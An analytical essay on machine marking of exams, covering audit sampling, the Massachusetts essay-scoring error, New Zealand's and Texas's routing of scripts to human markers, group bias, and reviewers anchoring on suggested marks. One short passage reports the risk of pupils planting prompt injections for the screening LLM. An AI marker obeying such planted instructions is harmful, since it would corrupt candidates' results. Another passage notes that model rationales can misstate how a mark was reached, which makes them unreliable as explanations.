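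The arithmetic also assumes that the sample is random. In Texas, the Dallas school district asked for thousands of state tests to be scored again, and about a third came back higher, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. The district had chosen which tests to send, so that figure cannot serve as an error rate for the state. It also needs to be compared with human marking, because some scores would also rise if people re-marked essays that other people had marked.

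The checkers must also be accurate. If they wrongly reject just 2 per cent of the 950 sound marks, they add 19 false errors to the 50 real ones, and the machine's error rate appears to be almost 7 per cent instead of 5. They should mark blind, and the body should monitor them with seed responses, as it does other markers. Williamson wants continuing evidence that the human checking works, and notes that there is no consensus yet on how much evidence would justify adopting this arrangement.

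### The Massachusetts error

In mid-July 2025, an elementary school teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that pupils' MCAS essays did not match their scores, and told the principal and the district. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, looked at three essays. One score seemed to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

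The state then found incorrect scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, according to the Boston.com report *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The department described the cause only as a temporary technical issue. Its contractor, Cognia, had the affected essays rescored, and the problem was resolved by early August. The department also said that an average of one or two students were affected in each of 145 districts, which seems inconsistent with the total, since 1,400 essays would be nearly ten per district.

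People were already scoring 10 per cent of the essays as a check. If that sample was random, it should have included about 140 of the faulty scores, yet the alarm came from a classroom. The public account includes no explanation. The checks may have compared totals and averages, where 140 cases among 75,000 would be easy to miss. If people disputed 5 per cent of the scores they checked in an ordinary year, that would be 3,750 disputes, and the fault would have added less than 4 per cent to them. Alternatively, the fault may have arisen after the comparison, between the scoring and the report.

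Crocker-Roberge suggested that a 90–10 split between machine and human scoring might not yet be accurate enough for high-stakes results. Checking a bigger sample would certainly have corrected more essays, but I would not expect it to fix a failure to notice 140 of them.

A rule about single cases would take less work. Whenever a person's mark and the machine's are as far apart as 0 and 6, someone should find out why on the same day, whatever the averages are.

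The safeguard that worked was the discrepancy period, when the state shows districts preliminary results and lets them report problems. It let someone who knew the pupils see both their essays and their scores. But it depended on one teacher looking closely in mid-July, and one such success doesn't show how often similar faults go unreported.

### Small groups and a rule for stopping

A sample large enough for the whole examination can be almost useless for a small group of candidates. Suppose 300 of 10,000 responses come from candidates who share a particular first language. A random 10 per cent check will include about 30 of them. If the checkers find two errors in those 30, the 95 per cent interval for the group's error rate runs from under 1 per cent to about 22 per cent. The machine's error rate for these candidates could be lower than for everyone else or four times as high.

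Setting a threshold for investigation does not solve this problem. Suppose the body investigates whenever it finds three or more errors among the 30. It will still investigate about 19 per cent of the time if the group's true error rate is the ordinary 5 per cent, and will fail to investigate about 15 per cent of the time if the true rate is 15 per cent. The remedy is to check more of the small group. Reading all 300, along with a tenth of the other 9,700, takes 1,270 readings instead of 1,000 and leaves no sampling error for the group. The body then has to weight the results when it works out the overall error rate, and it has to know who belongs to the group, which examining bodies do not always record.

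A small consistent shift in marks can harm a group without producing any seriously wrong mark, so counting errors is not enough. Johnson and Zhang looked for such shifts in their 2024 study of GPT-4o. They compared the average gap between machine and human marks across racial and ethnic groups, then repeated the comparison among writers of similar ability, as estimated from human marks. The second comparison is needed because a machine that bunches all its marks towards the middle will mark down a group with many strong writers, even if it gives any two equally good essays the same mark. Duolingo similarly checks whether people with the same proficiency but different backgrounds do equally well on its questions.

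Johnson and Zhang's result is now dated, as are most of the published verdicts. The studies Williamson lists tested models from 2023 and 2024 and generally advised against high-stakes use without careful evaluation, although Henkel and colleagues found GPT-4 about as good as expert raters on short answers in a low-stakes setting. In January 2026, Ofqual's chief regulator still cited Johnson and Zhang's study to argue that a systemic problem can be hidden inside an opaque system (Bauckham, 2026, *Ofqual boss*). The study remains good evidence that such a problem can occur, but an examining body would need a new test on its own candidates to learn whether the model it is about to buy has the same problem, a different one or none.

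Group bias in the marks also undermines the later steps in the case for a test, however well those steps are argued. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) treats that case as a chain of assumptions, from what a candidate did in the test to what the score shows about real life.

Monitoring is of little use unless somebody has decided in advance what would stop the automated marking. Suppose the 10,000 responses arrive evenly over ten days and people check 100 a day. At the normal error rate they will find about five errors a day. The body might decide to suspend automated marking on any day with 11 or more. A system working normally would be suspended by chance about one day in 90. If the error rate trebled to 15 per cent, the rule would have about a 90 per cent chance of stopping the system on the first day. A lower limit would catch faults sooner but cause more false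 alarms, so the choice depends on how much harm a day's delay does compared with a day of bad marks. Whoever makes the decision also needs the authority to hold back results, and trained people who can take over the marking.

### Marks that nobody can explain

Even if a system passes every check, it may still be unclear how it arrives at its marks. Williamson points out that, without further evidence, nobody could know whether an opaque system had based its mark on the first half of a response and ignored the rest. Someone can test for this by cutting or replacing the second half of a few hundred responses and seeing whether the marks change, but such tests cover only the flaws that someone has thought to check for.

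A language model's rationale does not reliably show how it reached a mark, because the model generates the rationale as more text, and nothing forces that text to match the calculation behind the mark. Turpin and colleagues found such mismatches in 2023. A model might mark an essay down for its spelling and then give thin use of evidence as the reason, which can be persuasive because the essay may well have that weakness too. People who check a sample should therefore not see the model's rationale before they mark.

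Specialists can also use techniques such as saliency methods, which estimate how much each word or feature contributed to a mark. Many such explanations come from a second model built to imitate the marking model, and they can be wrong about how the marking model produced the mark. In 2024, Lottridge and colleagues judged that no available method explained the marks of deep neural networks very well.

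Some philosophers think this demand is unfair. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) accept that neural networks are opaque but argue that people are not much less so. An examiner cannot inspect her own brain, and the reasons she gives for a mark of 7 may also have been constructed afterwards. They argue that AI already meets the standard set by human decisions in some respects, and that critics are demanding an unrealistically high one.

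Maclure replied in 2021 that this compares the machine with the wrong thing, because a single judge may be biased or inconsistent, but courts have procedures to limit the damage. Marking has similar procedures, such as standardisation, seed responses and the use of senior examiners. Adams added in 2023 that we understand other people's decisions partly because we know the social norms they follow, so it matters less whether those people can explain them.

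Maclure's argument is stronger, though it does not rule automation out. An examining body can also build procedures around a machine, as the safeguards above attempt to do. But a human examiner is easier to correct. If a supervisor tells an examiner that she is too hard on short answers, the examiner can usually understand the criticism and change. With a neural network, according to Lottridge and colleagues, engineers can try little beyond adjusting the training settings or adding data.

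As a compromise, Ferrara and Qunbar (2022) would accept a partly opaque system if a significant portion of its features were explainable and relevant, and if its marks were at least as accurate as human ones. Nobody has yet settled what "significant" means. Garrett and Rudin (2023) call it a myth that opaque systems are always or usually more accurate, and in marking, opaque systems do not always do better than simpler ones. When an opaque system and an explainable one perform equally well, the explainable one is the obvious choice.

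In Bauckham's view, even a technically perfect system fails if people do not understand how it works or who is responsible for its mistakes. Better agreement figures would not resolve his concern, which is whether candidates can accept and challenge a result.

### Candidates who write for the machine

When a score decides whether someone can study or settle abroad, candidates look for shortcuts. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) describes how Pearson dealt with the most common one in PTE Academic, memorising a script that will pass as an answer to almost any question. Some candidates tried to suit the software without meaning to cheat. Bad coaching had led them to believe that speaking unnaturally fast or in a robotic voice would raise their scores.

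In 2022 Pearson introduced software that estimates how likely a response is to contain a lot of memorised material. If the estimate was above a set threshold, the response scored zero with no human decision. To test the software on writing, Pearson had two people judge 2,000 essays without seeing the software's results. They agreed on 1,530. Among these were 16 essays that the software had flagged but both people had passed. The researchers re-read them and concluded that the software was right about all 16.

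That result is reassuring, but it leaves out the 470 essays on which the two people disagreed, which are surely the hardest, and whoever re-read the 16 knew that the software had flagged them. Because people agreed only about 80 per cent of the time on what counts as a memorised answer, Pearson kept the automatic threshold high, and in 2024 it brought in human raters for the content of two speaking tasks to judge the doubtful cases.

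Human marking might not have been safer. Hughes and Clesham point out that a human rater sees too few responses to recognise every script in circulation, while software can compare answers from the whole population. But detection has to continue for as long as the system is used. Pearson searches websites and social media for new scripts and keeps retraining its detectors, so anyone who budgets for a marking system should also budget for this work.

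Test designers may also favour tasks that software can mark. In *Testing Academic Language Proficiency*, Cushing (2025) compared the Duolingo test with TOEFL and concluded that a commitment to automated question-writing and scoring limits how fully a test like Duolingo's can represent academic English. ETS, which published the report, owns TOEFL and so has an interest in the comparison. The conclusion is still plausible, because a task that combines several long texts is harder to mark automatically, and a company that has promised automated marking has a reason to leave it out.

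In schools, pupils might learn to write in whatever bland or flowery style the system rewarded. Bennett and Zhang also wondered how knowing that the audience cannot understand or react to the work affects a writer. But software that marked coursework could save teachers some time, and Williamson thinks it could even benefit teaching if teachers helped decide what the system should reward.

### Examiners and standards

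If automation left fewer teachers working as examiners, teaching could suffer too, because teachers use what they learn from marking in their lessons. Training courses could replace some of that experience, but Williamson doubts that they would last, since schools can postpone them, unlike exam marking.

The loss would also weaken the stopping rule. Suppose one examiner can mark 500 responses in a season. An examination with 10,000 responses then needs 20 examiners, and a 10 per cent sample needs two. If the machine fails halfway through, the remaining 5,000 responses need ten examiners, and the body has only two. It could pay a reserve, or rotate a larger pool of teachers through the sample checks to keep more of them in practice, but either would reduce the saving.

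A system trained on marked responses also keeps applying the standards of the year they were marked. History teachers may come to value a kind of argument that examiners in 2024 hardly ever saw, but a system trained on 2024 marks will still apply the old view. Human examiners would have adjusted gradually through their teaching and their discussions at standardisation. A general-purpose model that works from a mark scheme is easier to update because someone can rewrite the scheme, although the model's training data also stops at a certain date.

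Teachers' idea of good work can change while the system's marking stays the same. Retraining the system every year would solve this problem, but it requires new human marks, and so examiners who still mark enough to have their own views. Checking a sample can give some warning. If blind checkers disagree with an unchanged system a little more each year, and always about the same kind of answer, teachers' idea of good work has probably changed, and senior examiners have to decide whether the marks should change too.

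## What happens when the machine marks most responses and sends the rest to people?

A random check leaves most of the machine's errors in place. Routing is meant to make better use of the same human effort. The machine marks every response, and a rule then selects those whose marks are most likely to be wrong or would do the most harm if wrong. People mark the selected responses, and their marks replace the machine's, while all other responses keep the machine's marks.

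The most common reason for sending a response to a person is low confidence in the machine's mark. In Texas, engineers train a second statistical model to predict, from the pattern of the marking model's output, whether the machine's mark will match a human's. They train it on responses that already have both marks. If the marking model gives a 2 and a 3 almost equal odds, for example, a match is less likely than if it strongly favours the 3.

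A rule can also select responses with an unusual form, such as an essay that wanders off the topic. It can select responses close to a pass boundary, regardless of how well the machine has marked them, because one mark too few fails a candidate who was exactly on the pass mark but is harmless to one far above it. The rule can also add a random audit, which shows how often the machine goes wrong on responses that nothing else would have picked out.

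A confidence flag is itself a prediction, so it can be wrong. It will also tend to stay off when the machine and its human markers make the same error, because their marks match.

### How far to trust the machine

Coverage is the share of responses for which the machine's mark stands. The error rate within that share matters too. Sending more responses to people lowers coverage, and it also lowers the error rate if the flag picks out the responses the machine is more likely to mark wrongly.

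In the invented examination, the machine gets 500 of 10,000 responses seriously wrong and people get 4 per cent wrong. Suppose the examining body ranks the responses by the machine's confidence in its marks and sends people those with the lowest confidence first.

| Sent to people | Coverage | Machine errors that stand | Error rate within the machine's share | Errors by people | All wrong marks |
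|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 500 | 5.0% | 0 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 300 | 3.3% | 40 | 340 |
| 2,000 | 80% | 200 | 2.5% | 80 | 280 |
| 4,000 | 60% | 80 | 1.3% | 160 | 240 |
| 6,000 | 40% | 25 | 0.6% | 240 | 265 |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0 | – | 400 | 400 |

Sending people 6,000 responses instead of 4,000 halves the error rate among the responses the machine marks, but the total number of wrong marks rises because people remove 55 of the machine's errors from the extra 2,000 responses and make 80 of their own. On accuracy alone, the body should keep sending responses to people until it reaches a batch that the machine marks at least as accurately as they do.

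Such a table requires human marks for responses on both sides of the threshold. If people mark only the flagged responses, the body learns how well the machine marks the responses it handles worst, but not how well it marks the ones left to it.

Many errors can remain even when coverage is high. In a 2026 study of marking in a physics olympiad, the machine's marks for 1,724 of 1,898 question parts had high confidence and no flag. Accepting all these marks would have given coverage of about 91 per cent, but 87 of them, about one in twenty, were more than one point off.

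### New Zealand's plan for 2025

The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) has used routing since 2025 for Literacy Writing, a test that pupils typically take in Year 10, at about 14 or 15. Each candidate writes two pieces, one of about 150 words and one of 250 to 300. Each piece gets a mark from 0 to 4 on each of four criteria (accuracy, content, language and structure), so the maximum score is 32. The result is either Achieved or Not Achieved, and candidates who do not achieve can retake the test.

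Schools wanted results sooner so that they could help pupils before their next attempt. According to NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*, results in 2025 came 3.5 to 4.5 weeks earlier than in 2024 because of automated marking and other changes to the process. The aim was not to save money. NZQA's chief executive, Grant Klinkum, wrote in March 2025 that the authority would spend less on markers, but that the cost of fitting the new system into the old technology would cancel out any saving in the short to medium term.

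His email also shows how NZQA weighed the threshold. In a pilot with about 35,000 responses, machine and human marking had agreed roughly 80 per cent of the time. With 50,000 candidates expected, having people mark the 5,000 responses closest to the boundary would raise "theoretical" agreement to 83 per cent, and having them mark 20,000 would raise it to 93 per cent. Klinkum did not say whether agreement meant the same mark or the same result.

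On the simplest reading, every response that a person marks counts as agreed, because the person's mark stands. The first option then has 90 per cent coverage and leaves 8,500 disagreements among the 45,000 responses the machine keeps, or 19 per cent. The second has 60 per cent coverage and leaves 3,500 among 30,000, or 12 per cent. Picking responses at random would have brought overall agreement to 82 and 88 per cent. Choosing those near the boundary therefore adds one point in the small version and five in the large one. (Disagreements are not all machine errors, of course, since people disagree with one another as well.)

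This arithmetic matters for a claim Klinkum made to School News (2025). He said that machine marking agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and that adding 40 per cent check-marking took agreement "far higher than human-to-human". Agreement rises because the check-marked responses are given the human mark. It would also rise sharply between two people if one could overrule the other on 40 per cent of scripts. The figure fairly describes how many results depend on a disputed machine mark, but it does not show that the machine and people together mark better than people alone.

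### The first live marking

In May 2025 the machine marked more than 55,000 writing assessments. NZQA contracted 43 experienced markers to blind-mark scripts near the boundary. It said it chose these scripts because a changed mark there is most likely to change the result, and because the machine agrees less with people there. The markers also marked every response with a low-confidence flag, whatever its mark. Repetitive or very short writing could trigger the flag.

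If only one of a candidate's two pieces qualified for machine marking, people marked both. This rule requires some extra reading, but it prevents a script from being marked partly by a person and partly by a machine.

People marked 20,128 "student responses", which NZQA said was equivalent to over 36 per cent of candidates. These are probably whole scripts, since the data NZQA later released to reviewers contain about 19,000 human-marked answers to the first question alone. The machine and the markers gave the same mark on a criterion 64.9 per cent of the time, and came within one mark of each other 99.3 per cent of the time. NZQA had set a target of more than 90 per cent for agreement within one mark.

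Dong, Darr and Lawes (2026) explain in *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance* that those marks came from a commercial product, which did the live marking in both 2025 assessment events. NZQA had meanwhile built its own model, which it used only for quality assurance in the second event. The three reviewers work for the New Zealand Council for Educational Research (NZCER), which NZQA commissioned to evaluate its model.

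Dong and colleagues compared the in-house model with the human marks from May 2025 and found 79.7 per cent exact agreement on each criterion, with a QWK of 0.717. The commercial product had reached 64.9 per cent exact agreement, but some of the improvement may come from merging marks of 0 and 1, which can raise exact agreement but not lower it. They called the result better than typical agreement between two people, but their benchmark, a QWK of about 0.6, came from published research and a trial of another writing test. They did not have two independent human marks for the same New Zealand scripts.

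The model may also have been tested on the same responses it was trained on. ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment* (2026), an external technical review commissioned by NZQA, mentions 38,689 responses as training data and checks the model's agreement on 38,689 records from May 2025. If they are the same responses, the model may have had an advantage. Its developers used cross-validation, which tests a model on portions of the data left out of its training. This would remove much of the advantage if the reported marks came from those portions. ClearPoint criticised the lack of documentation about testing, so NZQA had good reason to want new evidence from a live event.

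### May 2026: the in-house model goes live

That evidence came in May 2026, when the in-house model did the operational marking for the first time. The model is a route D system, meaning a general language model (here DeBERTa) trained further on marked responses. A separate LLM looks for off-topic writing and for signs that a pupil may be at risk, such as references to self-harm, which need attention regardless of the mark.

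Dong and Darr (2026), in *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, describe how NZQA chose scripts for people to mark:

- all scripts with a low-confidence or safety flag, roughly 5,500
- up to 1,000 scripts on which the machine had given marks of 1 or 4
- around 10,000 scripts near the cut score.

Together these came to about 16,500 scripts, or 30 per cent of the total, and people again marked them blind. After cleaning the data, the reviewers had 32,406 responses with both human and machine marks. The two agreed exactly on 79.6 per cent of criterion marks and were within one mark on 99.8 per cent. For the total mark out of 16, they agreed exactly on 40.1 per cent of pieces and were within one mark on 84.5 per cent, with a QWK of 0.872.

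These are good figures, but the percentages make the machine look better than it is because the human marks vary so little. For content on the first question in the first week, people gave a 3 to 6,724 of 8,686 responses. A machine that gave every response a 3 would have matched the human mark 77 per cent of the time, compared with 83.5 per cent for the real one, and would have come within one mark 95 per cent of the time. It would also have easily passed NZQA's earlier target. QWK shows the difference more clearly, since such a machine would score zero, while the real one scored 0.766.

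The machine also seems to separate the criteria less than people do. The correlations between content, language and structure were 0.61 to 0.63 in the human marks but 0.90 to 0.93 in the machine's rounded marks, so the machine was close to giving one overall mark three times. This need not affect who passes, but the separate marks may be a poor guide to what a pupil needs to practise.

For routing, the typical size of an error matters more than the average agreement. The machine's total for each piece was typically about 1.2 marks away from the person's. If errors on the two pieces are independent, the typical error on a whole script is about 1.7 marks, and about one script in 20 will be more than 3.4 marks out. The band of scripts that people mark therefore needs to extend at least three or four marks on each side of the boundary. The machine was also slightly harsh, by 0.29 of a mark on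 each piece, so the band ought to extend a little further below the boundary than above it.

### Why the reviewers wanted a random sample

Dong and Darr warn against treating their statistics as estimates for all the responses, because NZQA had deliberately chosen scripts that were difficult, extreme or near the boundary, and left out most of the ordinary ones.

Agreement between the machine and human markers on the responses sent to people could be too high or too low as an estimate of agreement on the rest. Low-confidence responses should lower agreement. Adding very weak and very strong scripts widens the range of marks, which tends to raise QWK, while concentrating on scripts near the boundary narrows the range again.

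The way scripts are selected also makes progress hard to measure. Exact agreement rose from 72.7 per cent in late 2025 to 79.6 per cent in May 2026, after NZQA retrained the model. But NZQA selected scripts differently in 2025, using the commercial model's marks and no special group for marks of 1 and 4, and the questions and candidates were different too. Dong and Darr seem right to say only that the improvement is consistent with successful retraining.

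Their remedy is to add a random sample of 500 to 1,000 scripts, possibly with two human markers for each. Even 500 would estimate an error rate of 5 per cent to within about two percentage points. NZQA might find room for them easily: the low-confidence group in late 2025 included 1,360 empty responses, about a quarter of it, and software can detect those without troubling anyone. (An empty page takes a marker no time to read, so the saving in hours would be smaller.)

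A random sample would also show how often the machine makes large errors with no flag. Among 129,624 criterion marks, the reviewers found about 254 that differed from the person's by two points or more, and picked out three of these rare cases for NZQA to investigate. If the same rate held in the other 38,500 or so scripts, there would be about 600 more such marks that no person had seen. Few would change a result, since those scripts were not near the boundary, but a script on which the machine failed completely could get the wrong result.

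The reviewers also suggest that NZQA could shrink the boundary group, or have people review the machine's marks there instead of marking blind. NZQA could easily test a smaller group on existing marks by counting how many human marks outside the narrower band would have changed a result. If people reviewed the machine's marks, NZQA would lose its independent evidence, because people who have seen a mark may give one closer to it.

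### When the flag goes wrong

ClearPoint reports that NZQA tested the off-topic detector on 1,000 samples and found 100 per cent precision, which means that every response it flagged was off-topic. Precision doesn't measure how many off-topic responses the detector missed. If the sample contained 20 and the detector flagged only 10 of them and nothing else, its precision would still be 100 per cent. An examining body needs both figures, but the number missed is more important for routing, because a missed response keeps its machine mark, while a false alarm adds only a few minutes of marking.

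Dong and Darr were unsure whether the detector would catch a pupil who copied out the question or the marking criteria, which is on topic but isn't a piece of writing. They also raise prompt injection, where a pupil writes an instruction to the LLM to try to change its output. They think this is less likely, because the pupil would have to guess that an LLM screens the work and what it looks for. But the threat grows as more pupils learn that software marks their writing.

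Other risks come from how flags and answers are handled. When ClearPoint examined the system in autumn 2025, staff were transferring low-confidence flags by hand because of a technical limitation. If they missed a flag, even a correctly flagged response would never reach a human marker. NZQA also lacked a reliable record of each candidate's final answer. It reconstructed the text from snapshots taken every 30 seconds to five minutes, and could not be certain which one the candidate meant to submit. Sending the response to a human marker does not solve this, because the marker reads the same reconstructed text.

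By the time of ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Technical Review Report* (2026), which followed the live event, NZQA had dealt with most of the earlier recommendations. Four approvers now tested each new version of the model, and someone checked the results before they went out. Staff still had to download and clean the candidates' responses by hand, and they could not run a marking job with a previous version of the model. Because NZQA intends to retrain the model before each major event, it would want to be able to do this if somebody later asked how a candidate's mark came about. ClearPoint's review did not cover accuracy or bias.

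Routing affects the next model as well as the current results, because only people's marks are available for retraining. After the late 2025 event, NZQA selected 5,899 responses to the first question and 6,088 to the second, taking 80 per cent of those with very low or high totals and 30 per cent of those in the middle. This gives the model more examples of rare marks. But Dong and Darr point out that NZQA pooled the two weeks of the event, which had different questions, and they advise sampling each question separately. A random sample would help here too, because without one a model learns hardly anything from ordinary responses away from the boundary, which it will go on to mark alone.

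### Texas in 2024

Texas splits marking between machine and people on a far larger scale. In spring 2024 its reading and language arts tests produced 9,690,388 written responses, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. People gave the score of record for 28.2 per cent of them. The machine gave it for the rest, just under 72 per cent, which is close to New Zealand's 70 per cent two years later.

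The state had planned to send about a quarter of responses to people. Roughly 10 per cent went to them at random, 16 per cent because the model had low confidence in its score and 2 per cent because the response or its score looked unusual. The low-confidence rule was meant to flag the tenth of responses with the lowest confidence, but it ran twice, with two versions of the model. Engineers trained the first version on responses from earlier years. Shortly after the test, they retrained it on part of the new random sample that people had scored, then rescored every response. Any response that either version flagged went to a person.

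This is one way to handle new questions, which have no marked responses to validate the machine against. Texas had field-tested its questions before, but it still preferred a model trained on responses from the current year's pupils. It used the random sample to audit the machine, retrain it and give the sampled pupils their final scores.

Sending people the lowest tenth also makes the workload predictable, so the state knows roughly how many scorers it needs. But the error rate then varies between questions. On an easy question, most of that tenth may already have the right score, while on a hard one, many responses just above the cutoff may have the wrong score. A body that cares most about accuracy would set a maximum error rate for each question and accept that the workload would vary.

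On the 16 short-answer questions, the machine matched the final human score on 87.1 per cent of responses on average in the random sample, while two human scorers matched each other on 84.8 per cent. As in the Hewlett competition, this comparison favours the machine, because the final score was set after an expert had resolved disagreements between the two people. Agreement was lower on essays, which receive one score from 0 to 4 and another from 0 to 6. Between 49 and 61 per cent of these scores matched exactly, depending on the question, and between 7 and 13 per cent were at least two points apart. Every question still met the state's criteria.

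The Texas Education Agency concluded that the low-confidence flag was working because the machine agreed poorly with people on the flagged responses. A full test also needs to measure how well the machine did on the responses above the confidence threshold. Evaluators can use the random sample for this by sorting it by confidence, removing the responses that the flag would have sent to people anyway, and counting the machine's errors in the rest.

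One of the unusual-response flags was nearly useless. It picked out responses made up largely of words absent from the training sample, but the machine and people agreed very closely on those, presumably because both gave them no marks. The agency considered no longer sending them to people. The machine may still mark an unusual response correctly, so a flag for such responses needs to be tested to see whether it finds marking errors.

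### Zeros that nobody checks

Before this routing, fixed rules in Texas gave some responses a zero without sending them to people. An essay got a zero if it had eight words or fewer, if about 80 per cent of it matched the reading passage or the question, or if it was mainly in Spanish. A refusal such as "I don't know" also got a zero.

About 10 per cent of essays, some 320,000, got a zero in this way. In the third grade, where children are eight or nine, the figure was nearly 16 per cent. Most of the zeros were probably right, since there is little to credit in eight words.

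However, the random audit seems to have left out the essays that the rules automatically scored zero. It covered 9.0 per cent of all essays, as a 10 per cent sample would if the automatic zeros were removed first. In the third grade, where there were more zeros, it covered only 8.5 per cent. If the audit did exclude these essays, nobody was routinely checking whether the rules were applied correctly, and the agreement figures cannot show whether they were. A pupil who quoted heavily from the passage and then made a good point in her own words could have received a zero. Fixed rules need their own audit, and a few hundred zeros would be enough to start with.

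### Fairness when the marker differs

Routing means that a machine can mark one candidate's response while a person marks another's in the same examination. Candidates have always had different human markers, but the examining body needs to show that the machine and the people apply the same standard. In Texas, the machine's average score on one two-point third-grade question was 0.91 in the random sample, while people averaged 0.81 on the same responses. The gap was within the state's limit, but pupils whose responses stayed with the machine gained a tenth of a point on average for reasons unrelated to their work.

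New Zealand's machine marked slightly harshly instead. The design limits the harm because students only pass or fail, and people mark the scripts near the pass mark.

An examination with several grades loses this protection. Suppose a paper has a grade boundary every ten marks, and people must mark every response within three marks of a boundary. Responses at six of every ten possible marks would then go to people, and most of the saving would be lost. If the band had to be five marks on either side, people would mark every response. New Zealand's coverage of 70 per cent is therefore a poor guide to what routing could save in an English history paper. Klinkum wrote that the writing standard was tightly defined, and that it was too early to judge how widely machine marking could spread to ordinary end-of-year examinations.

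New Zealand has people check the scripts that the machine narrowly passed as well as those it narrowly failed. Checking only the narrow fails would roughly halve this work and still rescue candidates who deserved to pass, and nobody who had passed would complain. But it would correct the machine's harsh errors and leave its generous ones, so the pass rate would drift upwards and the qualification would mean a little less.

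Groups of candidates may also differ in how often they get a human marker. If the machine flags responses from writers with English as a second language as low-confidence more often, more of their responses will go to people. That may protect these candidates from the machine's mistakes, or it may only expose them to human markers' habits instead. An examining body should compare flag rates as well as marks across groups, and look especially at groups whose responses the machine often mismarks but rarely flags.

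The New Zealand reviewers found no substantial extra bias. In May 2026 exact agreement was 80.7 per cent for Māori candidates and 79.1 per cent for others, and it was 79.6 per cent for both Pacific and non-Pacific candidates. But their detailed figures show that on all four tasks, the machine's marks put Māori candidates, Pacific candidates and those from schools with more socio-economic barriers slightly further behind than the human marks did. The largest difference, between schools with more and fewer barriers, was 0.055 on the 0 to 4 scale. In the second week, such differences would add up to about 0.4 of a mark on a 32-mark script.

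This is small, and the same candidates wrote both pieces, so the repeated pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. The pattern is still worth testing on a random sample, because the comparison included only scripts that eventually received a human mark and left out those that depend on the machine's mark.

The review gives exact agreement of between 70 and 74 per cent for the three socio-economic groups. These figures cannot be right for an event where overall agreement was 79.6 per cent and these groups made up most of the candidates. They fit the late 2025 event much better and probably belong to it.

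## Does a person who reviews every machine mark catch its errors?

With routing, most candidates still get a mark that no person has looked at. Under full review, the machine suggests a mark for every response, and a person reads the response and approves or changes the mark. Schools and colleges in England can already work this way on assessments they mark themselves. They can generally use AI help without permission as long as they tell NCFE, according to that awarding organisation's guidance, *Using AI to assist marking and feedback*. City & Guilds, another awarding organisation, says in its guide *Using AI with confidence* that human assessors stay fully accountable for the marks.

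Williamson is not sure that having a person review every mark is the safest way to use a machine's marks, even though a person is then responsible for every result. In her comparison of the possible arrangements, she lists no efficiency gain for full review and two ways it can go wrong. Reviewers can be influenced by the mark they have already seen, which is called anchoring, or they can approve marks without really thinking about them.

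Suppose an examiner marking from scratch would have given the League of Nations page 9 out of 12, but the machine suggests 6. She reads the page conscientiously, decides that 6 is too harsh and gives it 8. She may believe that she corrected the machine, but the candidate still gets one mark fewer than without the suggestion. An examiner who approves marks uncritically skims the page, sees nothing absurd about a 6 and accepts it.

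Checking is also a different task from marking. Williamson cites Graydon and Lehman (2025), who warn that people may be worse at checking work than at doing it, particularly when most of the work is right and the process lets them skip the thinking needed to do it. If a machine makes serious errors on 5 per cent of responses, its reviewer sees 19 sound marks for every bad one.

Reviewing saves limited time because reading the response is most of the work. If marking a one-page response takes four minutes and reviewing a suggested mark takes three, 10,000 responses need 500 hours instead of 667. Williamson also thinks a disagreement should go to a second marker, which would add 33 hours if it happened on 5 per cent of responses. Reviewers could save far more time by spending one minute on each response, but they would hardly be reading it.

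### An experiment with wrong marks

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a deliberately wrong mark. Each teacher saw one exercise with five answers, a list showing which answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. About half the teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and the rest saw work with only one, which deserved 2. The researchers also randomly told each teacher that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system. The teacher then gave a mark.

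A teacher could find the fair mark by counting the correct answers, and keeping the suggested 5 would miss it by three points. When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' marks were off by an average of 1.39 points if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.59 if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.10 to 0.50 points. When the suggestion was too generous, the average errors were about 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

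The paper focuses on the label, but the size of these gaps matters more to an examining body. The teachers had a list of the correct answers and still left roughly half of the error uncorrected. They left more of it when the suggested mark was too generous, whichever label it had. An examining body that read only about the extra deference to harsh AI marks might wrongly expect its reviewers to correct generous ones well.

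Anchoring may not explain all of this. No group marked without a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how close to 8 or 2 the teachers' own marks would have been. Some teachers wrote that grading should allow for illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances, and a teacher who thinks that way might never give a 2. The averages also don't show what share of teachers caught the error. A gap of 1.59 could mean that about half the teachers kept the 5 and the others corrected it fully, or that nearly everyone moved about halfway.

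The study was also an online survey in which each teacher marked one exercise and earned 50 cents for charity. Trained examiners whose supervisors watch their work may be more careful. But their task is harder, because a history essay doesn't come with the correct parts already ticked.

The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was largest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because they thought the AI was competent. That explanation is doubtful because teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's even when the mark was harsh, and they gave those ratings after marking.

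### Marking with and without a suggestion

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), experts marked essays with and without a language model's scores and explanations. Their average QWK was 0.71 without the model and 0.77 with it, while the model alone reached 0.73. Novices also improved with the model, to about the level of experts.

This is the best result for assisted marking among these studies, because the experts would have reached only 0.73 if they had copied every machine mark. However, it doesn't show that they caught the machine's errors. Averaging two imperfect marks tends to cancel some of their errors, so an expert who moved every mark halfway towards the machine's, without checking whether it was right, might have improved as much.

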